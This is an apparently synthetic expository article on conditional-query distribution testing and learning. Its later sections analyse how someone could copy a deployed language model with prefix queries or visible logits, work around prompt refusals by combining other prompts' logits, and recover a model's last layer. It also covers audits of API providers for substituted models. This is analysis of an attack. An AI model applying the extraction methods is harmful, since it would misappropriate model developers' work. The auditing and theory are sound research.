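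The hidden level also becomes easy to find, because every path from the root crosses it and the next-bit probabilities along any one string reveal the bias. If an interface returns the probability of each token it generates, a single query is enough.

These savings depend on how many token probabilities the interface lists. If it lists only those of the few most likely tokens at each step, computing the probability of a text made entirely of listed tokens still takes one lookup per token. For an unlisted token, the lowest listed probability gives only an upper bound, and the algorithm has to go back to sampling for a more precise estimate.

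## Why testing a distribution is easier than learning it

Adar's simulation returns samples and probabilities from a distribution close to D, but it has to make new queries for almost every request. Reproducing D without further access requires a complete description, such as a table of probabilities or a program that generates strings. Learning D means producing such a description of a distribution within ε of D in total variation distance. A tester only has to answer yes or no, while a learner has to get most of the N probabilities roughly right.

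Learning D takes N/ε² ordinary draws when D can be any distribution. Conditional queries reduce that number by at most a constant factor, even if the learner can condition on any set.

### Counting the possible distributions

Paninski's paired distributions, which gave the lower bound for uniformity testing, also show why learning is hard. Each of the N/2 pairs has one element of probability (1 + α)/N and one of (1 − α)/N, and either element can be the more likely one, so there are 2^(N/2) such distributions. Many of them differ in only a few pairs and so are close together, but a standard result from coding theory guarantees a collection of 2^(Ω(N)) in which any two differ in at least a quarter of the pairs. Each differing pair adds 2α/N to the total variation distance, so any two members of the collection are at distance at least α/4, which is 4ε when α = 16ε.

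If a learner outputs a description within ε of the true distribution, every other member of the collection is at least 3ε from the output, so the output identifies the true distribution. The answers to the learner's queries must therefore contain enough information to pick out one of 2^(Ω(N)) possibilities.

Each answer is one of N elements, so q queries have at most N^q possible sequences of answers. Once the learner's random choices are fixed, the answers determine every later query set and the final output, so the learner has at most N^q possible outputs. Learning requires at least 2^(Ω(N)) possible outputs, so q must be at least on the order of N/log N. This bound holds for any query sets, however the learner chooses them.

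For a domain of a billion elements, the collection has about 2^(94,000,000) distributions and each query's answer gives at most 30 bits, so the learner needs at least 3 million queries. Testing uniformity at ε = 0.01 takes about 10,000 queries on a domain of any size, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### How little each answer reveals

The counting bound is much too low, because each answer gives the learner far less than log N bits of information about which distribution in the collection is the true one. Under every distribution in the collection, a query on a set S returns each element of S with probability close to 1/|S|. Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers*, prove that an answer therefore gives at most on the order of α² bits. Since the learner needs on the order of N bits in total and α is proportional to ε, it must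 make Ω(N/ε²) queries. Up to a constant factor, that many ordinary draws are also enough. For a billion elements and ε = 0.01, N/ε² is 10¹³.

Finding out which way one pair is tilted takes about 1/α² answers from that pair. A learner can get them from pair queries or from ordinary draws that fall in the pair, but each answer is evidence about only one pair, and the learner has to find the tilt of most of the N/2 pairs. A uniformity tester can stop once it finds a single tilted pair. Learning a histogram without labels takes only about log N queries at fixed accuracy, up to smaller factors, because all the distributions in the collection have the same histogram.

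Learning can even become harder than with ordinary draws if the learner can only query certain sets. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a developer who trains a generative model on data from several providers, each of which covers part of the domain. The developer can't learn the relative probabilities of two elements that never appear in the same provider's data. Suppose D gives one of them probability 2/3 and the other 1/3. Swapping these probabilities changes D by a distance of 1/3 but doesn't affect the answers to any query.

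If every pair of elements appears together in some available set, Õ(N²/ε²) queries are enough to learn D, and some collections of sets require about that many. Suppose one element holds half the total probability, the others share the rest almost evenly, and every available set consists of the heavy element and four light ones. A query then returns a light element only about 4 times in N, so nearly all the answers are useless for comparing the light elements. With pair queries, the learner can leave out the heavy element, and Õ(N/ε²) queries are enough. Interval, subcube and prefix queries allow conditioning on the whole domain, so a learner with any of these can instead learn D from N/ε² ordinary draws.

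### Properties that take about N queries to test

Most of the properties discussed so far take few conditional queries to test, but Chakraborty and colleagues prove that some take Ω(N), even for adaptive testers that can condition on any set. At a fixed ε, no property needs more than O(N) queries, because a tester can learn D with that many and then check the property on the learned description.

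Their proof starts from testing properties of bit strings, where the tester reads individual bits of a string and has to decide whether the string belongs to a given set P or differs from every member of P in at least a fraction ε of its positions. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron showed that for some sets P, the tester has to read a constant fraction of the string.

Linear codes give an example of such a set. Choose a random linear code containing 2^(m/2) strings of m bits, for large m. For almost every such code, the bits in any tenth of the positions of a random member are distributed exactly like fair coin tosses. The same is true of a random string of m bits, which almost certainly differs from every member in more than a tenth of its positions. A tester that reads fewer than m/10 bits therefore can't distinguish a member from a string that is far from the code.

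Chakraborty and colleagues turn each string into a distribution as follows.

1. Take a string x of N/2 bits and append its complement, in which every bit is flipped. The resulting N bits contain equally many 0s and 1s.
2. Give element i of the domain probability 3/(2N) if the i-th bit is 1, and 1/(2N) if it is 0.

For example, x = 011 becomes 011100, and the six probabilities are 1/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. The complement makes the probabilities add up to 1 for every x. If two strings differ in a fraction δ of their positions, their distributions are at distance δ/2, so a string far from P becomes a distribution far from those that represent strings in P.

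An algorithm that can read x can answer any conditional query on the distribution that x defines. Given a set S, it picks a random element of S and reads the bit that determines its probability. If the bit is 1, it returns the element. If the bit is 0, it returns the element with probability 1/3 and otherwise starts again. This makes an element with bit 1 three times as likely to be returned as one with bit 0, as the distribution requires. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/3, so an answer takes at most three reads on average.

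A distribution tester that makes q queries therefore gives a string tester that reads about 3q bits. If testing P requires reading Ω(N) bits, testing the corresponding property of distributions requires Ω(N) conditional queries.

Testing whether D equals the distribution for one particular string takes only about 1/ε² queries, because that is identity testing. Testing whether D equals the distribution for some string in the linear code is harder, because the code contains 2^(N/4) strings and the input doesn't specify which one to compare D with.

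### Too little information or too much computation

The lower bounds above count queries and hold even for learners with unlimited computing power, so the difficulty they describe is the statistical one of getting enough information. A learner can also face a computational difficulty, where it has all the information it needs but can't use it in a reasonable time. Reducing the number of queries doesn't remove this computational difficulty.

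Pseudorandom functions are an example. A secret key selects a pseudorandom function f from a family. Anyone with the key can compute f quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell f from a function whose values are all chosen at random, even if it can query f at any inputs it chooses. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but cryptographers know how to build them from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. Much of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

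Let D produce strings of n = 256 bits, each a uniformly random 128-bit string x followed by the 128 bits of f(x), where f has a 128-bit key. A prefix query on x returns f(x), so it is a query to f. A learner can answer every other prefix query with one call to f. If the prefix stops partway through x, the learner fills in the rest of x at random and computes f(x). If the prefix extends into f(x), the learner computes f(x) and checks whether the prefix agrees. If it doesn't, the prefix has probability zero and the answer gives no further information.

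Two queries almost always contain enough information to determine D completely. Of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, on average about one wrong key matches the first answer by chance, and the second answer almost certainly rules it out. Two ordinary draws would be just as informative. But finding the key by trying every possibility would take about 10¹³ years at a billion billion keys per second.

No other efficient method can learn D either. Suppose an efficient learner made prefix queries and then produced a program whose output distribution is within distance 0.1 of D. The following test would then distinguish f from a random function.

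1. Run the learner, answering its queries by calling the function.
2. Run the program once to get a string, and split it into x and y.
3. Ask the function for its value at x, and check that this value equals y and that the learner never asked about x.

With f, the check succeeds about 90% of the time, because the program is close to D and the learner has queried only a tiny share of the 2¹²⁸ inputs. With a random function, the values at new inputs are independent of the data the learner received, so the check succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The test would therefore distinguish f from a random function efficiently, which contradicts the definition of f.

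Ordinary draws give the learner f(x) at random inputs, and prefix queries give it f(x) at inputs of its choice. The definition of a pseudorandom function already allows for chosen inputs, so choosing them doesn't help an efficient learner copy D. This argument doesn't cover subcube queries, because a learner can fix the last 128 bits to request an input that produces a given output, and the definition doesn't allow for such requests.

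An efficient algorithm can still check whether two of these distributions with unknown keys are the same, even though it can't reproduce either of them. It can send the same x to both and compare the answers, which almost certainly differ if the keys do. The general equivalence tester, which makes Õ(n/ε²) prefix queries, also needs little computation.

### Distributions that depend on a few coordinates

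Learning becomes much easier when the distribution is known to have a simple structure. In a k-junta distribution over n-bit strings, for example, the probability of a string depends on only k of its coordinates, so the remaining coordinates are independent fair coin tosses. The learner doesn't know which k coordinates matter. Subcube queries mainly save computation when learning such distributions.

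Suppose 100-bit strings are random except that ten secret positions contain an even number of ones with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. Finding the ten positions is a case of the noisy parity problem. Any nine of them look like fair coin tosses, so checking nine or fewer positions at a time reveals nothing. About 1,100 ordinary draws contain enough information to identify all ten, but the obvious way to find them is to check all 17 trillion sets of ten positions.

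With subcube queries, the learner can draw a string and fix all but a random tenth of its bits. About 39% of the time, this leaves exactly one of the ten secret positions free. Because the other nine are fixed, the free one takes its more likely value 3/4 of the time, and 300 queries are enough to distinguish it from the other free bits, which are fair coin flips. The learner then keeps that position fixed and looks for the next, finding all ten after about 7,000 queries. Fewer ordinary draws would be enough, but with subcube queries the computation is trivial.

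*Learning and Testing Junta Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (Chen, Jayaram and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm for any k-junta distribution. The algorithm keeps a list of the relevant coordinates found so far, fixes them to their values in a draw from D, and applies a random restriction to the others. It then looks for biased coordinates among those left free. Chen and colleagues prove that if D isn't close to any distribution that depends only on the listed coordinates, some restriction of this kind produces a noticeable total bias, as in their uniformity tester.

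That bias may be concentrated in one coordinate or spread over many. If b coordinates share it, each has a bias of about ε/√b, which takes about b/ε² queries to detect, up to logarithmic factors. Those queries reveal all b coordinates at once, so the average is still about 1/ε² per coordinate. Because b is unknown, the algorithm tries 1, 2, 4 and so on. After Õ(k/ε²)·log n queries it has a good enough list of at most k coordinates. It then learns the distribution over the 2^k settings of those coordinates, which takes O(2^k/ε²) ordinary draws.

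Subcube queries are easy to answer even on a join, which combines several database tables into one that can be far larger than the originals. Chen and colleagues point out that sampling from a join with certain attributes fixed is the same as filtering each table and then sampling from the join of the filtered tables. A conditional sample therefore takes only slightly more work than an ordinary one.

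The table compares the two kinds of access for n = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds for learning from ordinary draws come from *Learning junta distributions, quantum junta states, and QAC⁰ circuits* (2024), which improved on the first results, by Aliakbarpour, Blais and Rubinfeld.

| Task | Ordinary draws | Subcube queries |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: number of samples | 2^k·k·log n/ε², or 7 × 10⁶ | (k·log n + 2^k)/ε², or 10⁵ |
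| Learning: computing time | n^k·2^k/ε², or 10²⁵ | (k·n·log n + 2^k)/ε², or 8 × 10⁵ |
| Testing whether D is a k-junta: number of samples | 2^(n/2)/ε², or 10¹⁷ | (k + √n)/ε², or 2,000 |

Given the newer bounds for ordinary draws, subcube queries reduce the number of samples needed to learn juntas by a factor of at most about k·log n, but in this example they reduce the computing time by a factor of 10¹⁹. Chen and colleagues explain that the n^k would be very hard to remove with ordinary draws, because a faster algorithm would also solve the junta problem. In that problem, a learner sees random inputs labelled by an unknown yes-or-no function that depends on only k of the input's bits, and has to learn the function. They say a running time significantly better than n^k would be a major breakthrough. Liu and Moitra describe most research on conditional queries, including the work on juntas,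 as aimed at reducing the number of samples rather than avoiding computational obstacles.

Conditioning on arbitrary sets instead of subcubes would hardly reduce the number of queries further. Chen and colleagues prove that even then, learning a k-junta takes on the order of (log C(n, k) + 2^k)/ε² queries, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of n. Simple counting isn't enough to prove this because, for n = 100 and k = 10, a single answer is a string of 100 bits, while identifying the coordinates takes only 44 bits of information.

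Chen and colleagues get the stronger bound with a communication argument, which shows that the answers carry little information. Alice knows D, whose probabilities are all within a factor of 1 ± ε of uniform, and wants to send Bob the answers to a learner's queries. They use shared random bits to generate several possible batches of about 1/ε² answers, all drawn as if D were uniform. Alice goes through the batches and accepts each with a probability proportional to how much likelier it is under D than under the uniform distribution. She accepts one after a constant number of tries on average, and then sends Bob only its position in the list. A constant number of bits therefore conveys about 1/ε² answers, so a learner whose output determines 44 bits must make at least on the order of 44/ε² queries.

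The 2^k in the learning bound is the number of queries needed to learn an arbitrary distribution over k bits, so knowing which coordinates matter doesn't remove it. Testing whether D is a k-junta avoids this term because the tester only has to check that the other coordinates behave like fair coins. In the same setting with k = 50, testing takes on the order of 6,000 queries and learning takes about 10¹⁷.

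## What prefix queries give someone copying a language model

A copier tries to reproduce a model's output distribution by querying it. If the service continues the copier's text by sampling from the model, each query is a prefix query. Many of the algorithms described so far condition on pairs of strings or on large random sets, which a copier can't do. The table compares the best known bounds for 100-bit strings at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

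| Task | Ordinary draws | Prefix queries | Queries on arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing uniformity | 10¹⁷ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| Testing whether two unknown distributions are equal | 10²¹ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Estimating the distance between them | 10³² | 10⁸ | 10⁷ |
| Learning an arbitrary distribution | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |

Prefix queries keep most of the savings in the first three rows. But copying is the last row's task, and no kind of query helps with it if the distribution can be anything. Any advantage for a copier must come from factors the table leaves out, such as computing time or special structure in the model.

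### Contexts that the model rarely produces

One prefix query can condition on any beginning, however improbable. Someone copying a model can therefore get its answers to a particular legal question even if only one in 10¹⁸ of the texts it generates from scratch would begin with that question.

Total variation distance does not reflect this benefit. A copy that answered the question with nonsense would be at most 10⁻¹⁸ further from the original, because the distance weights each context by how often the model would write it. Users of a copy choose their own prompts, so the copier cares more about how much the answers differ on those prompts.

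Liu and Moitra use a stricter standard in one of their proofs, calling two distributions ε-conditionally close if their next-token distributions are within distance ε after every prefix, however rare. The total error over a continuation is at most the sum of the errors at each token, so if the next-token distributions are always within 0.001, the distributions of 100-token continuations are within 0.1 after any prompt. A copier can measure the next-token probabilities after any particular prefix, though not after every prefix.

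The copier still has to know which prefix to query. If a model behaves differently only when the prompt contains a secret 128-bit code, a copier who tried 10¹² codes would find the right one with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

### Recovering a secret from noisy answers

Choosing prefixes can also make a computation easy when it would be hard with ordinary draws. The standard example is noisy parity, which came up earlier with subcube queries. Each string consists of 128 random bits followed by a label. The label is 1 if a secret subset of the 128 positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, except that the source flips it 10% of the time. A copier who finds the subset can reproduce the distribution.

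Without the flips, each draw would give one linear equation about the subset, and the copier could solve for it with a few more than 128 draws. With the flips, about a tenth of the equations are wrong and the copier doesn't know which. A few hundred draws still contain enough information to identify the subset, but finding it takes a search. One method is to pick 128 draws, assume none of their labels were flipped, solve the equations and check the answer against other draws. The assumption holds with probability 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in 700,000, so a computer could find a 128-bit secret this way. For 1,000 bits, it would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. Faster algorithms exist, but their running time also grows nearly exponentially with the length of the secret, and most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists.

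Kakade and colleagues point out that prefix queries avoid the search. The copier submits 128 bits of which only one is 1. The label then depends only on that position, so it is 1 with probability 90% if the position is in the secret subset and 10% if it isn't. The copier submits the same query 31 times and takes the majority answer, which is wrong only if the source flips at least 16 labels, which happens about 7 times in a billion. Repeating this for all 128 positions takes 3,968 queries and finds the whole subset with a failure rate of less than one in a million. With 15 queries per position, the failure rate would still be below 1%. At 31 queries per position, a 1,000-bit secret takes 31,000 queries and hardly any computation.

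A few hundred ordinary draws would be enough with unlimited computing time, and the copier makes more queries than that here. Prefix queries help because they let the copier learn about each position separately, while the label of an ordinary draw typically mixes about half of the secret positions. Only about one ordinary draw in 2¹²¹ would contain exactly one 1.

Other secrets stay hard to find even with prefix queries. A pseudorandom function, for example, is hard to learn even when the learner chooses the inputs.

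### Models with few kinds of continuation

These two examples differ in a quantity called rank. For texts of T tokens and a prefix length t, consider a table with a column for each possible prefix h, a row for each possible continuation f, and the probability Pr[f | h] in each entry. The distribution has rank S if, for every t, this table has rank at most S as a matrix, which means that every column is a weighted sum of the same S columns, possibly with negative weights.

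In noisy parity, the continuation depends only on whether the prefix has an odd or even number of ones in the secret positions. The table has only two distinct columns, so its rank is at most 2 however long the strings are. With a pseudorandom function, most 128-bit inputs give different outputs, and the rank is around 2¹²⁷.

Hidden Markov models, which early language-processing systems used, also have low rank. Such a model moves at random among S hidden states and emits a token at each step. Given the current state, later tokens don't depend on earlier ones. After any prefix, the distribution of continuations is therefore a mixture of the same S distributions, one for each state, so the rank is at most S.

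Liu and Moitra prove that a copier can learn any distribution of rank S using prefix queries. With probability at least 1 − η, the copier gets a program whose output distribution is within total variation distance η of the original. The number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the vocabulary size V. Unlike Adar's simulation, the program needs no further queries.

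Kakade and colleagues had earlier proved a similar theorem with an extra condition. The number of queries in their theorem also grows with the inverse of the distribution's fidelity, which measures how clearly samples reveal the differences between columns. Fidelity is low when some column differs only slightly from a weighted sum of others, or when only rare prefixes reveal a difference. For noisy parity with 10% flips it is at least 0.32, so their theorem covers that case, but for some hidden Markov models it is exponentially small. Kakade and colleagues found no sign that these cases were truly hard, and left open whether the condition was necessary. They did not need the condition when the copier sees exact probabilities.

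Liu and Moitra's algorithm samples prefixes of each length and keeps at most S of them. It chooses these so that weighted sums of their continuation distributions approximate the distribution of continuations after almost any other prefix. It generates text one token at a time. At each step, it draws the next token from the weighted sum for the text so far, then computes new weights, limited in size, for the kept prefixes that are one token longer.

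The limit on the weights stops small errors from multiplying at every token. An error that doubled each time would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 tokens. Forcing the weights back within the limit means projecting them onto the nearest permitted point, which can itself increase the error. If "nearest" refers to total variation distance, the projection can double the distance to the true distribution. Liu and Moitra instead minimise the KL divergence. This projection never increases the divergence from the true distribution if that distribution is permitted, which it nearly is, so the errors add up over the text instead of multiplying.

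Polynomial bounds can still be enormous. To estimate one entry of a matrix that their algorithm uses, Kakade and colleagues prove a bound of order

k¹⁰V²T⁴/ε⁶,

where k is the number of prefixes it keeps. For noisy parity with 128-bit strings and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁸ queries, compared with 4,000 for the method that queries one position at a time. For ten kept prefixes, 50,000 tokens and texts of length 100, it is about 10³³. The true requirement may be far lower, since these numbers come from a proof that wasn't meant to be economical. But the theorems establish only that the difficulty doesn't grow exponentially.

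### The structure of real language models

Real language models don't have low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that among many sampled prefixes, hardly any continuation is plausible after more than one. The prefixes' columns therefore barely overlap, and none is a weighted sum of the others. A model that can repeat a 20-bit string from its prompt needs a rank of about a million, because each of the 2²⁰ strings has its own continuation.

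They look for structure in the logits instead. The logit of a token is the logarithm of its probability, shifted so that the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary average zero. In their table, each row is a prefix, each column is a continuation and a possible next token, and each entry is the logit of that token after that prefix and continuation. If this table has rank d, then d numbers are enough to describe everything about a prefix that affects later tokens. The repeating model above has a far lower rank by this measure.

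*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives evidence that real models come close to this structure. The researchers computed parts of the table for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 continuations. Any such table is a sum of simple components, and the components' sizes fell steadily. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, the size of the i-th largest component was proportional to i^(−0.536). An exponent above 1/2 means that a fixed number of components is enough for a given accuracy, however large the table grows. For a smaller version of OLMo before any training, the exponent was 0.374, which means the number of components has to grow with the table, so the structure comes from training.

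Some rows of this table can also be approximated by combining others. Golowich and colleagues reconstructed a model's continuations of a target prompt by combining its next-token logits after other prompts, including prompts made of shuffled tokens. The reconstructions diverged less from the model than its own earlier training checkpoints did. This could help a copier if a service refuses certain prompts, but the experiment used queries on the target prompt to find the weights for combining the logits. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could supply these weights, but they did not test this.

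Their learning algorithm requires the copier to see the logits of all possible next tokens, because samples don't give enough information about rare tokens. Suppose the second of two tokens has probability e⁻⁶⁰ after one prefix and e⁻³⁰ after another. No realistic number of samples would contain it in either case. But if the algorithm combines rows of logits using a weight of 1/60, the second token gets a probability of 27% in the first case and 38% in the second, so tokens that never appear in the samples can still affect the result. With visible logits, the algorithm learns any model of approximately low logit rank in polynomial time.

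The algorithm repeatedly tests its copy against the model. It keeps a set of test continuations, uses them to compute weights, and checks the resulting predictions on freshly sampled text. If a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the failure to the set and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction in a d-dimensional space, so there can be only about d failures at each position, up to logarithmic factors. Kakade and colleagues' algorithm for exact probabilities works in a similar way, and both resemble Angluin's method for learning finite automata. A failed test is so informative because of this d-dimensional structure, since finding one wrong probability in an arbitrary distribution corrects only that probability.

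Choosing queries also creates a risk that ordinary sampling avoids. If a distribution is only approximately low-rank, a few ordinary samples won't distinguish it from an exactly low-rank one. But a learner that chooses its queries may query texts that the model almost never produces, where the approximation can be badly wrong. Golowich and colleagues note that Liu and Moitra's algorithm can do this, because at each step it may pick a token with more than twice the probability the model gives it, and these factors multiply along the text. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm queries only texts that join pieces of two ordinary samples, with an arbitrary token at the end of each piece.

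Golowich and colleagues call their theorem the first complete learning guarantee for a model that plausibly describes modern language models. But the theorem requires the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is some large constant. In their experiment with OLMo, the error fell much more slowly, as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

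### Checking whether two services run the same model

Comparing two models takes far fewer queries than copying one, and customers already have a use for such comparisons. Many companies sell access to the same openly published models, and some save money by storing the weights at lower precision, which slightly changes the output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes.

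In the main experiments, the tester takes 25 prompts and collects about ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from both the service and a trusted copy of the model. The test measures the similarity of two completions of the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose that two completions from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and one from each agree at only 10. The score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4, and it would average zero if the models were the same. The tester sets a threshold for the score by computing many scores from pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy. In the simulations, the threshold allows a false alarm 5% of the time.

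Gao and colleagues also tried counting only identical completions, which amounts to the collision counting that ordinary testers use. This performed much worse on long completions because exact repeats hardly ever occur, whereas counting matching positions gives useful information from every pair.

However, the expected score depends only on how often each token appears at each position. The source described earlier, which returns either 100 zeros or 100 ones, would therefore score the same as 100 fair coin tosses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that different models can have a score of zero, but argue that the changes companies actually make, such as lower precision, watermarks or further training, usually affect the number of matches.

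Their simulations support this for most of the changes they tried. With ten completions per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a watermark and several kinds of reduced precision, though it was much weaker against 16-bit precision, the mildest change. When a model was trained further on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass over the data. It detected every replacement of one model with another, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

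They then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting both full and 16-bit precision as faithful. The test flagged 11 of the 31 as different from the published models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

With Llama 3's vocabulary, a domain of 25 prompts and 50-token completions has about 10²⁵⁷ elements. Equivalence testing with ordinary draws on a domain that size takes about 10¹⁷¹ samples in the worst case. Gao and colleagues used 250 samples from each model, because reduced precision shifts token frequencies in many places at once, which is far from the worst case.

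*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", services suspected of misrepresenting the models they run. The study covered eight model configurations on four benchmarks, using a 5% false-alarm rate. At one provider, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave detectably different outputs from the official versions on both mathematics and science questions. These results broadly agreed with those of a separate method that identifies models from characteristic answers. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test compares outputs only on the prompts the tester sampled.

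A copier could use such a test to check whether a copy is good enough, but a failed test gives little guidance on how to improve the copy unless the model has the kind of structure that Golowich and colleagues exploit.

### Whether the separations matter for copying

The results in this field can be read as evidence of a large advantage for copiers. Someone who submits a prompt and receives a sampled continuation has exactly the access that the theory describes. This access reduces the number of samples needed to compare two distributions over 100-bit strings from about 10²¹ to 10⁴, and the reduction factor grows exponentially with string length. The advantage extends from testing to learning, because a copier who designs the prompts can learn noisy parity in seconds, which seems infeasible from passive data. The low-rank theorems extend it to a class of sequence models that includes every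 hidden Markov model with a moderate number of states.

There are several reasons to discount this. Most of the separations concern testing, and a copier who can verify a copy with few queries may still be unable to produce one. The largest reductions in sample count require conditioning on pairs or arbitrary sets, not just prefixes. Most of this research also aimed to reduce samples rather than computation, as Liu and Moitra remark and as Kakade and colleagues note when contrasting it with their own work. Even for testing, the theory describes the worst case. An ordinary tester needs 10²¹ samples only when an adversary has hidden the difference as well as possible, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that real differences between models are much easier to find.

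Comparing prefix queries with ordinary draws can also overstate the benefit of choosing prompts. An ordinary draw corresponds to a text that the model generates from an empty prompt, and few copiers would rely on those. A copier could more realistically collect transcripts of other people's conversations with the model, which already contain a wide range of prompts. Choosing prompts then helps only where the transcripts have gaps. In noisy parity, for example, transcripts with random inputs would be useless to an efficient copier, because only specially designed inputs isolate a single position.

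The importance of noisy parity therefore depends on whether real language models contain anything like it. Golowich and colleagues show that a model of logit rank 2 can already represent noisy parity, so the structure they measured doesn't rule it out. But they also note that developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a practice called distillation. Its popularity suggests that much of a model's ordinary behaviour can be learned without solving a problem of this kind. The attacks that Liu and Moitra cite as having recovered the last layer of a deployed model rely instead on the small size of the internal vector from which a model computes its next-token logits. This vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary, so the logits after many different prompts reveal that layer's structure. For such an attack, seeing the logits matters more than choosing the prompts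 carefully.
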